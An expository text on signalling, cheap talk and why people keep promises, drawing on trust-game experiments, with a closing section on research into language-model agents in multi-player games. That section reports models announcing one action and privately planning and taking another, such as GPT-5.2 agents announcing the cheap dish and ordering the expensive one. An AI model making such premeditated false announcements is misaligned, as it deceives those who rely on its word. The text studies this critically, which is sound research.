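If words alone don't separate honest speakers from dishonest ones, an action that takes money or effort might. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in 1973 to explain why employers value education. Even if students learned nothing useful from a degree, it could show ability, as long as studying is easier for able people, so that only they find the degree worth the effort.

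A signal works if sending it lowers the sender's payoff by less than an honest sender gains from being believed and by more than a dishonest one gains. In one version of Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally always wants the demanding job. Getting it instead of the easy job raises her payoff by 2 if her ability is high and by 1 if it is low. A course that lowers her payoff by 1.5 in either case is therefore worth taking only if her ability is high.

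In the example game, being believed is worth $5 to a B who will roll and $9 to one who won't, so burning money in front of A before A chooses can't identify an honest B. A cheat would match any amount an honest B was willing to burn, and only a cheat would burn $7. To identify honest Bs, the signal has to cost a cheat more than it costs them. If a day of voluntary work costs a conscientious B the equivalent of $3 and a selfish B the equivalent of $10, only the conscientious B will do it.

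Burning money can reveal an intention in Aumann's game. Suppose Artemis publicly throws away 1.5 points before the hunt. If she kept them and hunted rabbits, she would get at least 7. If she throws them away and hunts rabbits, she gets at most 6.5. The only sensible explanation is that she means to hunt stag and expects Calliope to join her, which would leave her with 7.5. Calliope should therefore hunt stag too. Charness cites a result by Hurkens (1996) that even a tiny cost can be enough when only one player sends messages, and adds that a slight dislike of lying might serve as the cost.

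The inference in the stag hunt survives the delay between message and action because Artemis still wants to hunt stag after the points are gone. In general, a cost already paid gives nobody a reason to follow through. Suppose that on Thursday the friend who has offered to help with the house move turns down a paid shift for Saturday. He clearly means to help at that point. But if somebody offers him a concert ticket on Friday, the wages are lost whether he turns up or not. An intention can disappear overnight, while the ability someone demonstrates by completing a course usually lasts. A cost would hold the friend to his word only if it depended on what he does on Saturday, as a deposit would, and it would then be a commitment as well as a signal.

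### Proof and silence

Some facts can be backed by evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began separately in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Grossman and Milgrom showed why people with bad news may not get away with keeping quiet.

Suppose used cars have grades from 1 to 5, all equally common. Each seller has a certificate of the car's grade and can show or hide it but not forge it, and buyers pay whatever they expect the grade to be. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 3, so sellers of grades 4 and 5 would show their certificates. The remaining silent cars would then average 2, so sellers of grade 3 would show theirs. That would bring the average down to 1.5, and sellers of grade 2 would follow. Buyers can therefore take silence to mean grade 1. Economists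 call this process unravelling.

Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that the seller has a certificate. If half the sellers of each grade have none, buyers will pay about 2.6 for a car without one, and sellers with certificates for grades 1 and 2 can hide among those who have none. Unravelling also depends on someone wanting to reveal what they know. Farrell and Rabin describe a version of Sally who knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco will hire her to do that task if she names it, or as a manager at a higher salary if she doesn't. She prefers to keep quiet whichever task it is, so Rayco can't infer the task from her silence.

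Intentions create a more basic difficulty because B can't prove in advance what B will do, whereas B can prove a qualification with a licence or an exam result. This is true even if B is honest, so A would be wrong to treat the lack of proof as evidence that B will cheat. The friend could show his diary with the house move written in for Saturday, but this would only show what he was planning when he wrote it, and he could cross it out on Friday.

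B may be able to prove something about its type instead. Suppose half of the honest Bs in the example game can prove that they mind cheating enough to roll. Of a hundred Bs, thirty then show their proof, leaving thirty honest Bs and forty cheats who stay silent. A's trust in a silent B falls from 0.6 to 0.43, below the threshold, so A stops relying on silent Bs, including the honest ones who have no proof. Even good evidence of type stops supporting a prediction if the temptation to cheat grows, because it could then outweigh B's dislike of cheating. A computer program might do better by disclosing the code that will choose its action, but the other player would also need to know that nobody will change the code before it runs.

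## Why do people keep promises that nobody can check?

Selfish players would send nothing in the investment game, but in Berg and colleagues' original experiment, senders gave an average of $5.16 of their $10 and got $4.66 back. *Trust Games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 runs of the game with more than 23,000 players. On average, senders gave half their money and receivers returned 37 per cent of what they could have. When the amount sent is tripled, a sender breaks even if the receiver returns 33 per cent, so people who trust strangers in this game roughly get their money back.

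The example game is a harder test of honesty, because A never learns whether B rolled.

### Promises in the example game

Charness and Dufwenberg ran the game in five versions, with 42 to 49 pairs of students in each. Out paid either $5 or $7. In two versions nobody could write, in two B could send A a note before A chose, and in one A could write to B. Writers could say anything or leave the paper blank. Every B then chose between Roll and Don't Roll without knowing whether A had chosen In, and B's choice counted only if A had.

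After the players chose, the experimenters asked about their beliefs. Each A guessed what percentage of Bs had rolled. Each B guessed the average guess of the As who had gone In, which shows how much trust B thought there was. Economists call this belief about somebody else's belief a second-order belief. Anyone whose guess was within five percentage points earned $5.

| Version | As who went In | Bs who rolled | Pairs with In and Roll | As' average guess | Bs' average guess |
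|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out pays $5, no notes | 56% | 44% | 20% | 41% | 46% |
| Out pays $5, B writes | 74% | 67% | 50% | 59% | 64% |
| Out pays $5, A writes | 67% | 39% | 26% | 50% | 58% |
| Out pays $7, no notes | 23% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 44% |
| Out pays $7, B writes | 47% | 49% | 31% | 57% | 55% |

When B could write a note, A players were more likely to go In and B players were more likely to roll, by 18 to 24 percentage points. Notes from A had no significant effect on either choice.

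Charness and Dufwenberg counted a note as a promise if it contained any statement that B intended to roll. Of the Bs who promised, 79 per cent rolled, compared with 33 per cent of those who wrote something else or nothing. Some Bs broke their promises, including one who had told A "You have my word", and some rolled without promising, including one who wrote mostly about needing to do laundry.

A could therefore learn a lot from a promise. When Out paid $7, the trust threshold was 0.7. Of the Bs who promised, 83 per cent rolled, compared with 16 per cent of those who did not, so a risk-neutral A should have gone In after a promise and stayed Out otherwise. Two-thirds of the As who received a promise went In, and 72 per cent of the As who received none stayed Out.

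Part of this gap probably arises because people who already plan to roll are more willing to promise it. But that can't explain why Bs rolled more often overall when they could write, so writing seems to have changed what some of them did.

A preference for fair shares doesn't explain the change, because a note doesn't change the payoffs. A wish to repay kindness doesn't explain it either. If A believes the promise, A chooses In expecting to gain, so B has less kindness to repay than if A had taken a gamble.

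### Guilt that depends on what A expected

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people feel guilty when they let others down. Let τ be B's estimate of A's trust. If B doesn't roll, A gets nothing, but B thinks A was expecting 10 × τ dollars on average. Let γ be the guilt that B feels, in dollars, for each dollar of A's disappointment. Not rolling is then worth 14 − 10γτ to B, and rolling is worth 10, so B rolls if

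γ × τ ≥ 0.4.

If B's γ is 0.6, B rolls when τ is at least two-thirds. If γ is below 0.4, B never rolls, however much A trusts them. This calculation leaves out any guilt B might feel after rolling a one. Including it raises the minimum γ from 0.4 to 0.48, because rolling then prevents only five-sixths of A's disappointment.

Games like this, in which payoffs depend on beliefs as well as actions, are called psychological games. In an ordinary game, the outcome that gives B $14 and A nothing has a fixed value to B. Here, if B's γ is 0.6, that outcome is worth $14 to B if B thinks A expected nothing, but only $8 if B thinks A was certain that B would roll.

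This explains how a promise could matter without binding anyone. If B's γ is 0.6 and τ is 0.46, the average guess without notes, B won't roll. But if B promises to roll and thinks the promise has raised A's trust to 0.7, B will. A's belief in the promise gives B a reason to keep it, which in turn makes A right to believe it. If B instead thinks A has dismissed the promise, B feels less guilty about breaking it. Charness and Dufwenberg give the example of poker, in which players expect one another to bluff and so bluff without guilt.

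A usually doesn't know how prone B is to guilt (γ), so Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2016), in *Incomplete-Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*, treat γ as part of B's hidden type. In their game, both players get 1 if A stays Out. If A goes In, B can share, which gives each player 2, or keep everything, which gives B 4 and A nothing. Keeping is worth 4 − 2γτ to B, so B shares if γτ is above 1. They analyse one version in which only B can feel guilt, which might suit a firm hiring a worker, and another in which either player can.

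In their model, B's choice depends on τ, B's estimate of A's trust given that A has gone In. A selfish, risk-neutral A in the example game goes In only if A's trust is above 0.5. If B knows this, B should put τ above 0.5, and will roll if γ is at least 0.8. If Out pays $7, going In reveals trust above 0.7, and a γ of 0.57 is enough. Guilt-averse Bs should therefore be more reliable when A has given up more to trust them.

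The results in the table were the opposite. Without notes, 44 per cent of Bs rolled when Out paid $5 and 25 per cent when it paid $7, while their guesses about A's trust hardly changed. Perhaps the Bs didn't draw the inference, or cared less about helping A when rolling would give A only $3 more than Out.

Other evidence in the experiment favours guilt. In all five versions, Bs who rolled gave higher guesses of how much As trusted them than Bs who didn't. When Out paid $5 and B could write, for example, the average guess was 73 per cent among Bs who rolled and 45 per cent among those who didn't. However, a B who has decided to roll for some other reason may assume that most people would do the same and that As expect it. Charness and Dufwenberg couldn't rule out this possibility, which psychologists call a false consensus effect.

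Two further comparisons are hard to explain by guilt alone. When A could write, Bs' average guess rose from 46 to 58 per cent, but they rolled no more often. Bs who promised guessed only 8 percentage points higher than other Bs, but were 46 points more likely to roll. The groups were small, but the gap suggests that promises work partly through something other than guilt.

### Keeping one's word

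People might dislike breaking a promise enough to give up the extra $4, whatever the other person expects. Charness and Dufwenberg doubted this explanation because Bs who made the same guess were no more likely to roll when they could write to A than when A could write to them. But both explanations predict that a promise will make B more likely to roll, so separating them requires an experiment that changes either A's expectation or B's promise to A, but not both.

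Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, did this by switching partners. In his experiment in Jena, pairs of people exchanged short messages before either person knew who would decide. Most participants promised to roll if chosen. A random draw then made one person in each pair B, who chose between Roll and Don't Roll, and the other A, who had no decision to make. The amounts were the same as in the example game, but in euros.

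Before B chose, Vanberg gave half of the Bs a new partner. He told these Bs about the switch and let them read the new partner's earlier conversation. The As didn't know whether a switch had happened, so an A who had received a promise had the same expectation either way. Bs who roll to avoid disappointing A should treat another person's promise to A like their own, whereas Bs who roll to keep their word should respond only to a promise they made to this A themselves.

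Among Bs who had made a promise, those who stayed with the same partner rolled 73 per cent of the time. Those who were given a new partner rolled 54 per cent of the time if that partner had received a promise from someone else, although Bs thought these partners expected almost as much. The rate was 52 per cent if the new partner had received no promise, and Bs knew that these partners expected less. The results fit a dislike of breaking one's own word, and show no sign that Bs wanted to meet expectations that other people had raised.

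In *Promises and Partner-Switch* (2021), Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa repeated the test in Rome with the example game itself, letting only B send a message. They found nearly the opposite. The table shows how often Bs rolled in the two experiments.

| Did B make a promise? | Which A did B face? | Vanberg, Jena | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The A who received it | 73% | 74% |
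| Yes | A new A with someone else's promise | 54% | 70% |
| Yes | A new A with no promise | 52% | 59% |
| No | The original A | 52% | 29% |
| No | A new A with someone else's promise | 54% | 31% |
| No | A new A with no promise | 56% | 39% |

In the Rome experiment, Bs who had made a promise cooperated 74 per cent of the time when paired with the A they had promised, and 70 per cent of the time when paired with an A who had received somebody else's promise. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but both rates were significantly higher than the 59 per cent for an A who had received no promise, as guilt aversion predicts.

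Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the form of communication explains the difference. In Jena, either person might end up depending on the other, and both could promise to roll, which looks like a deal. People may feel bound by a deal regardless of what the other side expects, whereas a one-sided promise may bind them mainly through the expectation it creates. This is plausible, but the experiments also used different students in different countries, and separating these causes would require running both designs in the same place.

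Another reason for A to take promises seriously is that they may partly reveal what kind of person B is, even if making one changes nothing. The lower half of the table shows what Bs did when they faced a new A who had received no promise. In Rome, Bs who had promised somebody else rolled 59 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for those who hadn't, though both groups thought A expected about the same. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues cite Ismayilov and Potters (2016), who argue that trustworthy people are more likely to make promises and that promises don't make people trustworthy. There was no such gap in Jena, possibly because 79 per cent of people there made a promise, so making one revealed less.

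A promise also seems to affect behaviour only if the other person hears it. Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, varied whether promises reached the other player, and found that only delivered promises had an effect. This counts against the idea that people keep promises just to make their actions match their words. Promises that arrived after the other player had decided whether to trust still had a smaller effect, so the promiser's sense of obligation can't rest entirely on having persuaded the other player to take a risk.

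### Telling B what A expects

An experimenter can tell Bs what A expects instead of asking them to guess. *Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments that did this, including one almost identical to the example game. In the simplest, each of 84 students in Stockholm divided 120 Swedish kronor between themselves and a stranger. The strangers had already guessed how much people would give on average, and each giver saw their own stranger's guess before deciding. The strangers didn't know the givers would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

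If givers were averse to guilt, those paired with strangers who expected more should have given more. The correlation between expectations and gifts was −0.075, indistinguishable from zero, and it was also close to zero in the other two experiments. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that false consensus might explain the earlier findings. They were more cautious in the version published in 2010, suggesting only that guilt aversion is smaller than researchers had thought.

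The method may have affected the result. In *A note on testing guilt aversion*, Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens compared three ways of measuring how expectations affect behaviour. Asking people what they think the other player expects gave much the same results as asking what they would do at each possible level of expectation. Telling them the other player's actual belief made them significantly kinder when that belief was low. If people are unusually kind to those who expect little, this could hide a tendency to give more to those who expect more.

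Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, used an unreliable random device to change what promisors thought the other person expected. This significantly changed how promisors behaved. They explain the result by conditional guilt aversion, the idea that people mind disappointing an expectation mainly if their own promise helped to create it.

Conditional guilt aversion explains more of the evidence than either of the simpler theories. The givers in Stockholm had promised nothing, so the strangers' expectations didn't affect them. In Jena, a B with a new partner hadn't created that partner's expectation. But the theory doesn't explain why Bs in Rome responded to promises that other people had made.

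The dispute is now about which expectations people feel responsible for, and whether exchanging promises creates an obligation of its own. The answer affects how A should behave after receiving a promise. Suppose B has a γ of 0.6 and has promised to roll, and A replies that there is probably only a 50 per cent chance of that. If only guilt restrains B, γ × τ falls to 0.3 and B no longer rolls, but A's doubt makes no difference if B dislikes breaking a promise for its own sake.

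### Does going In show that A expects a roll?

The discussion so far has focused mainly on what A expects. Economists often infer this from A's choice, but that choice may also reflect A's concern about who causes a loss.

In Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser's experiment in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004), player A could take a safe option that gave both players 10, or trust player B. If B honoured the trust, both got 15. If B abused it, A got 8 and B got 22. Each A stated the lowest probability of getting 15 at which they would give up the safe option. A then took the risk only if the actual share of Bs who honoured trust was at least that high, so it was in A's interest to answer honestly.

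Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked players how high the chance of a good outcome would have to be for them to give up a sure payoff and take a gamble. A risk-neutral player should have said 29 per cent. The average answer was 54 per cent when another person decided the outcome, and 32 per cent when chance decided it and the payoffs were the same. They call this extra reluctance to depend on another person betrayal aversion.

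In the example game, suppose that being betrayed feels as bad to A as losing another $2. A then stands to lose $7 instead of $5, and the trust threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.58. The effect might be weaker because A never finds out whether a zero came from betrayal or bad luck.

This evidence suggests that A needs to be more confident to trust a person than to take an ordinary gamble. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer report the opposite in *Trust versus Rationality*. In two experiments by Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2009), A could keep $5 or give it to B. If A gave it away, it became $20, and B could return $10 or keep everything. The experimenters also asked As how likely B was to return the money, and what chance of winning they would need to bet $5 to get $10 in a lottery.

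| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance that B would return $10 | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance of winning required in the lottery | 62% | 75% |
| As who should have trusted, given their own two answers | 30% | 30% |
| As who trusted | 64% | 56% |
| Bs who returned $10 | 79% | 90% |

About twice as many A players trusted as their own answers could justify, and B players were more honest than A players expected. Dunning and colleagues think A players trust partly because they feel they ought to. Refusing to trust a stranger implies that they may be dishonest, and people are reluctant to give that insult. Participants' reports of what they should do helped explain statistically why they trusted more than their expectations justified.

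Generosity doesn't seem to explain why As trust Bs. Adding a $10 prize for another person to a coin toss didn't make people more willing to bet their own $5. As also didn't seem to be trying to impress anyone, since they trusted just as often when their choice was completely private. Bs, however, honoured trust less often in private. Even so, the experimenters' ability to see choices doesn't seem to explain why Charness and Dufwenberg's Bs kept their promises, because a repeat of the example game that also hid choices from the experimenters gave statistically indistinguishable results.

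Dunning and colleagues also describe two experiments in which students played the same game in two forms. If A declined, each player got $5. If A trusted, each got $10 if B honoured the trust, while A got nothing and B got $15 if B abused it. In one form, B responded to A's choice. In the other, the experimenters presented the same payoffs as a prisoner's dilemma, with both players choosing at once between options labelled only by direction. (It wasn't a true prisoner's dilemma, because A had no reason to defect against a partner who cooperated.)

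In the trust form, 63 per cent of A players in one experiment and 56 per cent in the other took the risk, compared with 31 and 36 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma form. A players also expected somewhat less cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but this explained only part of the difference. Many students were puzzled to hear that the two situations were largely equivalent. In pilot studies, people likened the trust game to doing a favour or helping a friend, and the prisoner's dilemma to poker or roulette.

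Most of the replications that Dunning and colleagues cite come from their own group. But Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, also found that people were more willing to trust than to take an individual risk. Evans and Krueger list several studies on each side, and note that researchers often compare a trust decision based on a vague personal estimate with a gamble whose odds are stated. How As choose may also matter. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's study, As set a minimum probability for Bs in general, which may feel less insulting than refusing to trust one particular person.

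Betrayal aversion and a sense of obligation may both be real, and they push A in opposite directions. A's choice of In therefore doesn't show that A expects B to roll. When Out paid $7 and players couldn't send messages, 11 of Charness and Dufwenberg's As chose In. On average, those 11 thought that 36 per cent of Bs had rolled, which gave In an expected payoff of about $3.60.

Evans and Krueger found that expectations have more effect on trust when people have them in mind. They had 244 Americans make 24 trust decisions each. Among people who estimated B's reliability only after making all their decisions, each extra percentage point in the estimate was associated with 0.8 per cent higher odds of trusting. The figure was 6.3 per cent among those who estimated it just before each decision, and 13.5 per cent among those who were given a probability instead. People chose to trust in about 55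 per cent of decisions in all three groups, so thinking about the odds changed the situations in which they trusted but not how often they did so overall.

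## Do AI agents do what they announce?

Most people who promised to roll in the example game did so, although A could never prove that B had broken a promise. Researchers have started running similar tests on AI agents built on language models. They give a model the rules and payoffs of a game, ask it to announce what it will do, and then let it choose in private.

### Announcements the models did not write

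Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models from six developers in six games. Each game lasted one round and had three to five players.

| Game | Rules |
|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Players split the bill equally. An expensive dish costs 8 and is worth 10 to the person eating it. A cheap dish costs 2 and is worth 5. |
| El Farol bar | Going pays 10 if fewer than half the players go, and −5 otherwise. Staying at home pays 0. |
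| Fishing | Each player catches 0 to 5 fish and keeps them, unless the total is more than three per player. Then everyone gets nothing. |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteering pays 0. Not volunteering pays 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does. |
| Public goods | Each player has 5 tokens and contributes any number of them. The contributions grow by half and everyone shares them equally. |
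| Weakest link | Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and gets three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. |

The model read the rules, an instruction to maximise its own payout, and the actions that it and the other players had supposedly announced. It then chose what to do. Shi and colleagues tested every combination of announcements that affected the payoffs, asked each model five times and took its most common answer.

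On average, the models did not take the action they had announced in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and group size made little difference.

A player that ignores its own announcement will still often deviate from it, so that 56.6 per cent should not be compared with zero. If such a player picks whatever looks best given what the others have announced, its choice will differ from half of the announcements it might receive in a game with two actions, and from five-sixths of them in a game with six. With three games of each kind, it deviates in 66.7 per cent of scenarios. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7 per cent. Most of the other models deviated less often, so their announcements seem to have influenced them somewhat.

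Shi and colleagues then sorted the deviations by their effects, assuming that the other players did what they had announced. In one scenario, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has announced a catch of two, and the others four each. If the model catches two, the total is ten and everyone gets nothing. If it catches one, the lake survives and everyone is better off, which counts as a win-win deviation. If it catches none, it saves the lake for the others but gains nothing itself, which counts as altruistic.

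| Class of deviation | Effect on the model | Effect on the group | How often models took it when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No harm | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Harm | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Benefit | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No benefit | 19.3% |

On average, models were more likely to break an announcement for profit when doing so did not harm the group, but individual models differed widely. In the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, every profitable deviation harms the group. GPT-5 made every one of these deviations, while Qwen3-30B never deviated in the public goods game.

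Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the short explanations that came with 20,428 deviating answers for awareness of breaking a promise, on a scale of 1 to 5. About half scored 1, meaning the explanation didn't mention the announcement. The share was 19 per cent for Qwen3-235B and 83 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models broke promises without expressing any awareness of doing so. Their figures support this only weakly, because only four of the nine models failed to acknowledge the change (a score of 1 or 2) in most of their explanations. The explanations are also an uncertain guide to the choices. In one published example, the model concludes in its explanation that it should stick to its announced catch of zero, but its recorded catch is five.

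The main weakness of the experiment is that the models were assigned the announcements they broke. This gave every model the same scenarios, which makes the models easier to compare, but it also removed most of what makes a promise binding for people. The models hadn't chosen the words, nobody had relied on them, and many of the announcements were ones that no sensible player would make.

Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks a commitment someone else assigned to it would probably break its own as well. Vanberg's experiment with people gives some reason to doubt this, because Bs kept their own promises more often than promises other people had made. An announcement in a model's instructions looks more like someone else's promise than the model's own.

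### A plan, an announcement and an action

In a follow-up experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *When Agents Lie*) let the models write their own announcements. They had groups of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and ran each combination of game and group 20 times.

In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan stating what it intended to do and what it would tell the others. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. After reading all the announcements, each agent chose its action. Finally, the agents saw what everyone had done and earned, and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings went into the instructions for the next round.

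Shi and colleagues counted an agent's deviation from its announced action as premeditated if the agent had already planned something different from its announcement. The table covers groups of five agents that all ran on the same model. The first figure is the share of choices that differed from the announcement, and the figure in brackets is the share of those deviations that were premeditated.

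| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

No model was honest in every game or dishonest in every game. Llama deviated from its announcements in 10 per cent of its choices in the fishing game and 99 per cent in the bar game. Claude never deviated in 1,000 choices in the weakest-link game, but did so in most rounds of the volunteer's dilemma. A single figure for a model's reliability would therefore depend heavily on which game was used to measure it.

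The theory of cheap talk explains part of the pattern. Agents deviated least often in the weakest-link game, where an announcement of high effort is self-committing because a player who expects the others to match it does best by carrying it out. In the diner's dilemma, a player gains by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do, so a selfish player who announces the cheap one has no reason to order it. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish in nearly every round but hardly ever ordered it. People are not obviously more truthful in such games, since most senders in Charness's prisoner's dilemma also lied.

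Across the whole table, about 79 per cent of deviations were premeditated. The other 21 per cent were not necessarily dishonest, because an agent that announces early hears the other agents' announcements afterwards. If three others then say they are going to the bar, staying at home is sensible. Most of GPT-5.2's deviations in the bar game and the volunteer's dilemma were unplanned.

The instructions may have encouraged planned mismatches between what agents announced and what they did. They told each agent to maximise its own outcome, asked separately what it would do and what it would say, and stressed that nobody else would see the plan. An agent could reasonably take this as a hint that the two answers might differ. Shi and colleagues also caution that the plan is itself text generated by the model and may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

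Deviation rates changed over the ten rounds in some games. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 97 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the last, and Claude's fell from 100 to 8. In the diner's dilemma, Claude's rate fell from 100 per cent to 6 after one round, then settled between 12 and 28, while GPT-5.2's hardly changed. Llama's rate also hardly changed in the bar game. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 per cent to about a third.

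### Breaking one's word without doing harm

In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents deviated in 98 per cent of their choices and the GPT-5.2 agents in 97 per cent. The Llama groups averaged 2.99, close to the payoff each diner gets if everybody orders the cheap dish (5 − 2 = 3). The GPT-5.2 groups averaged 2.00, the payoff if everybody orders the expensive one (10 − 8 = 2).

GPT-5.2's agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Round after round, Llama's agents announced the expensive dish, which is the selfish choice, and then cooperated by ordering the cheap one. Shi and colleagues don't explain why. Llama's broken announcements harmed nobody, because diners who were told that the others would order the expensive dish got a smaller bill than they expected.

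The same false announcements could do harm in another game. If B in the example game says "I won't roll" but means to roll, a selfish A who believes this will choose Out, and they each get $5 instead of an average of $10. The harm from a false announcement depends on how other players respond to it, and the Llama agents ordered the cheap dish despite what they heard.

The deviation rate also depends on who writes the announcements. GPT-5 in the first experiment and GPT-5.2 in the second both ordered the expensive dish essentially every time. GPT-5 was given its announcements, and half of them were for the expensive dish, so its deviation rate was 50 per cent. GPT-5.2 wrote its own, nearly always for the cheap dish, and deviated 97 per cent of the time.

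A falling deviation rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. In the public goods game, a group's average payoff is 5 plus half of its average contribution, so we can calculate how much the agents gave on average from the published payoffs. These are the figures for the last round.

| Model | Choices that differed from the announcement | Average contribution (of 5 tokens) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
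| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 0.1 | 5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 2.1 | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90% | 0.4 | 5.21 |

GPT-5.2's agents came to give what they announced, which was almost nothing. Claude's agents also came to do what they announced, and they became more generous. Llama's agents still didn't reliably do what they announced, but they gave more than GPT-5.2's.

The agents rated one another on whether their announcements were truthful, not on how well they were treated. The cooperative Llama diners gave one another an average of 1.07 out of 5. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 agents, both kept ordering the expensive dish and earned 2.00 in every round. After a few rounds they began to announce this truthfully, and their ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4. A high rating here meant that an agent could predict the others' actions from their words, which is useful, but it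 did not mean the agent could rely on them to order the cheap dish.

To judge an agent from these experiments, readers need at least three figures: how often its actions match its words, how often it does what others need, and how much they lose when it doesn't.

### Mixed groups

Agents from different developers may treat the same announcement differently. Shi and colleagues placed one or two agents of one model in a group otherwise made up of another. The largest losses came in the diner's dilemma. When one Llama agent was grouped with four GPT-5.2 agents and announced first, it averaged 0.82, while the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and the others 2.62. When it announced last, after hearing all the others, its average fell to 0.23 with the GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 with the Claude agents.

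Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treats announcements as commitments, and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding. This would matter to anyone connecting agents from several companies, but other evidence in the same paper fits it badly. In the all-Llama groups, agents heard four others announce the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one anyway. An agent that tends to order the cheap dish whatever it hears would also lose in mixed groups. When one Llama announced first among four Claudes, Llama's orders matched Claude's announcements 55 per cent of the time, and Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80 per cent of the time.

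The losses weren't consistent either. When two Llamas joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llamas averaged 4.38, which was 2.85 more than their partners, and neither explanation predicts this.

One agent can earn much more than the others without exploiting them. In the bar game, a lone Claude among four Llamas averaged 8.55 when it announced last, 8.51 more than they did. (The paper's main text puts the gaps in this game below 0.40, but its detailed results contradict this.) The Llamas nearly always stayed at home, so they got about zero, as they did in a group of their own, and Claude took a seat that nobody else was using. In the diner's dilemma, the Llamas did lose by playing with Claude. A Llama averaged 2.99 in an all-Llama group and 1.95 in a group that contained one Claude announcing first.

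A model's record among copies of itself may be a poor predictor of how well it will do, or how it will treat others, in groups that include other kinds of players.

### Does talk make agents steadier?

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) presents messages more favorably. The experiment used four small models that anyone can download, Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of one of four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, snowdrift (in which each player would rather cooperate than let both defect) and harmony (in which cooperating is always best). Lorè and colleagues also varied the setting, for example by describing the game as a business matter or as international relations. In half of the pairs, each player sent the other one sentence before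 every round.

Four models played four games in six settings, with and without messages, which gave 96 comparisons based on 19,200 pairs. Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 comparisons and less steady in five. They also increased the share of cooperative actions by between 18 and 23 percentage points, depending on the game, and raised average payoffs in all four games.

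Much of the drop comes from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they switched actions in more than 90 per cent of rounds, even in the harmony game, where one action is always better. Lorè and colleagues suggest that these models may simply avoid repeating their last answer, though they didn't test this. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 14 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon.

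The effect also didn't always depend on what the message said. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games, replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated text, and used the model's probabilities to calculate expected switching. In Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points and the unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. In Falcon, the unrelated text reduced it slightly more than the real message did.

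These findings are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues, because an agent can be consistent without being honest. Lorè and colleagues recorded whether an agent repeated its previous action, not whether it did what its message said. GPT-5.2 in the diner's dilemma announced one dish and ordered the other in almost every round, so it would score close to zero for switching between actions and close to 100 per cent for deviating from its announcements. Shi and colleagues had no groups that played without announcements, so their results can't show whether announcements helped or hurt. Talk may make agents more cooperative on average even if many announcements are false.

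When A is deciding whether to rely on B, a steady B is easier to predict in a repeated game, because A can learn what B does and ignore what B says. Steadiness doesn't help in a single round, since A has no record of B's past actions.

### Help that earns no credit

An agent may do something useful without announcing it, and other agents may never learn who did it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies this problem with a game based on Holmström's model of teams. Each of two agents has a case with several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, but checking incurs a query cost, k, and means giving up a reward of 0.35 that it could earn on its own case. It can then post an anonymous warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose correctly.

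To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced one agent with a fixed script, so that the team succeeded if the tested model made the query and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share, α, of it. A model that cares only about its own payoff should therefore help if

α > 0.35 + k.

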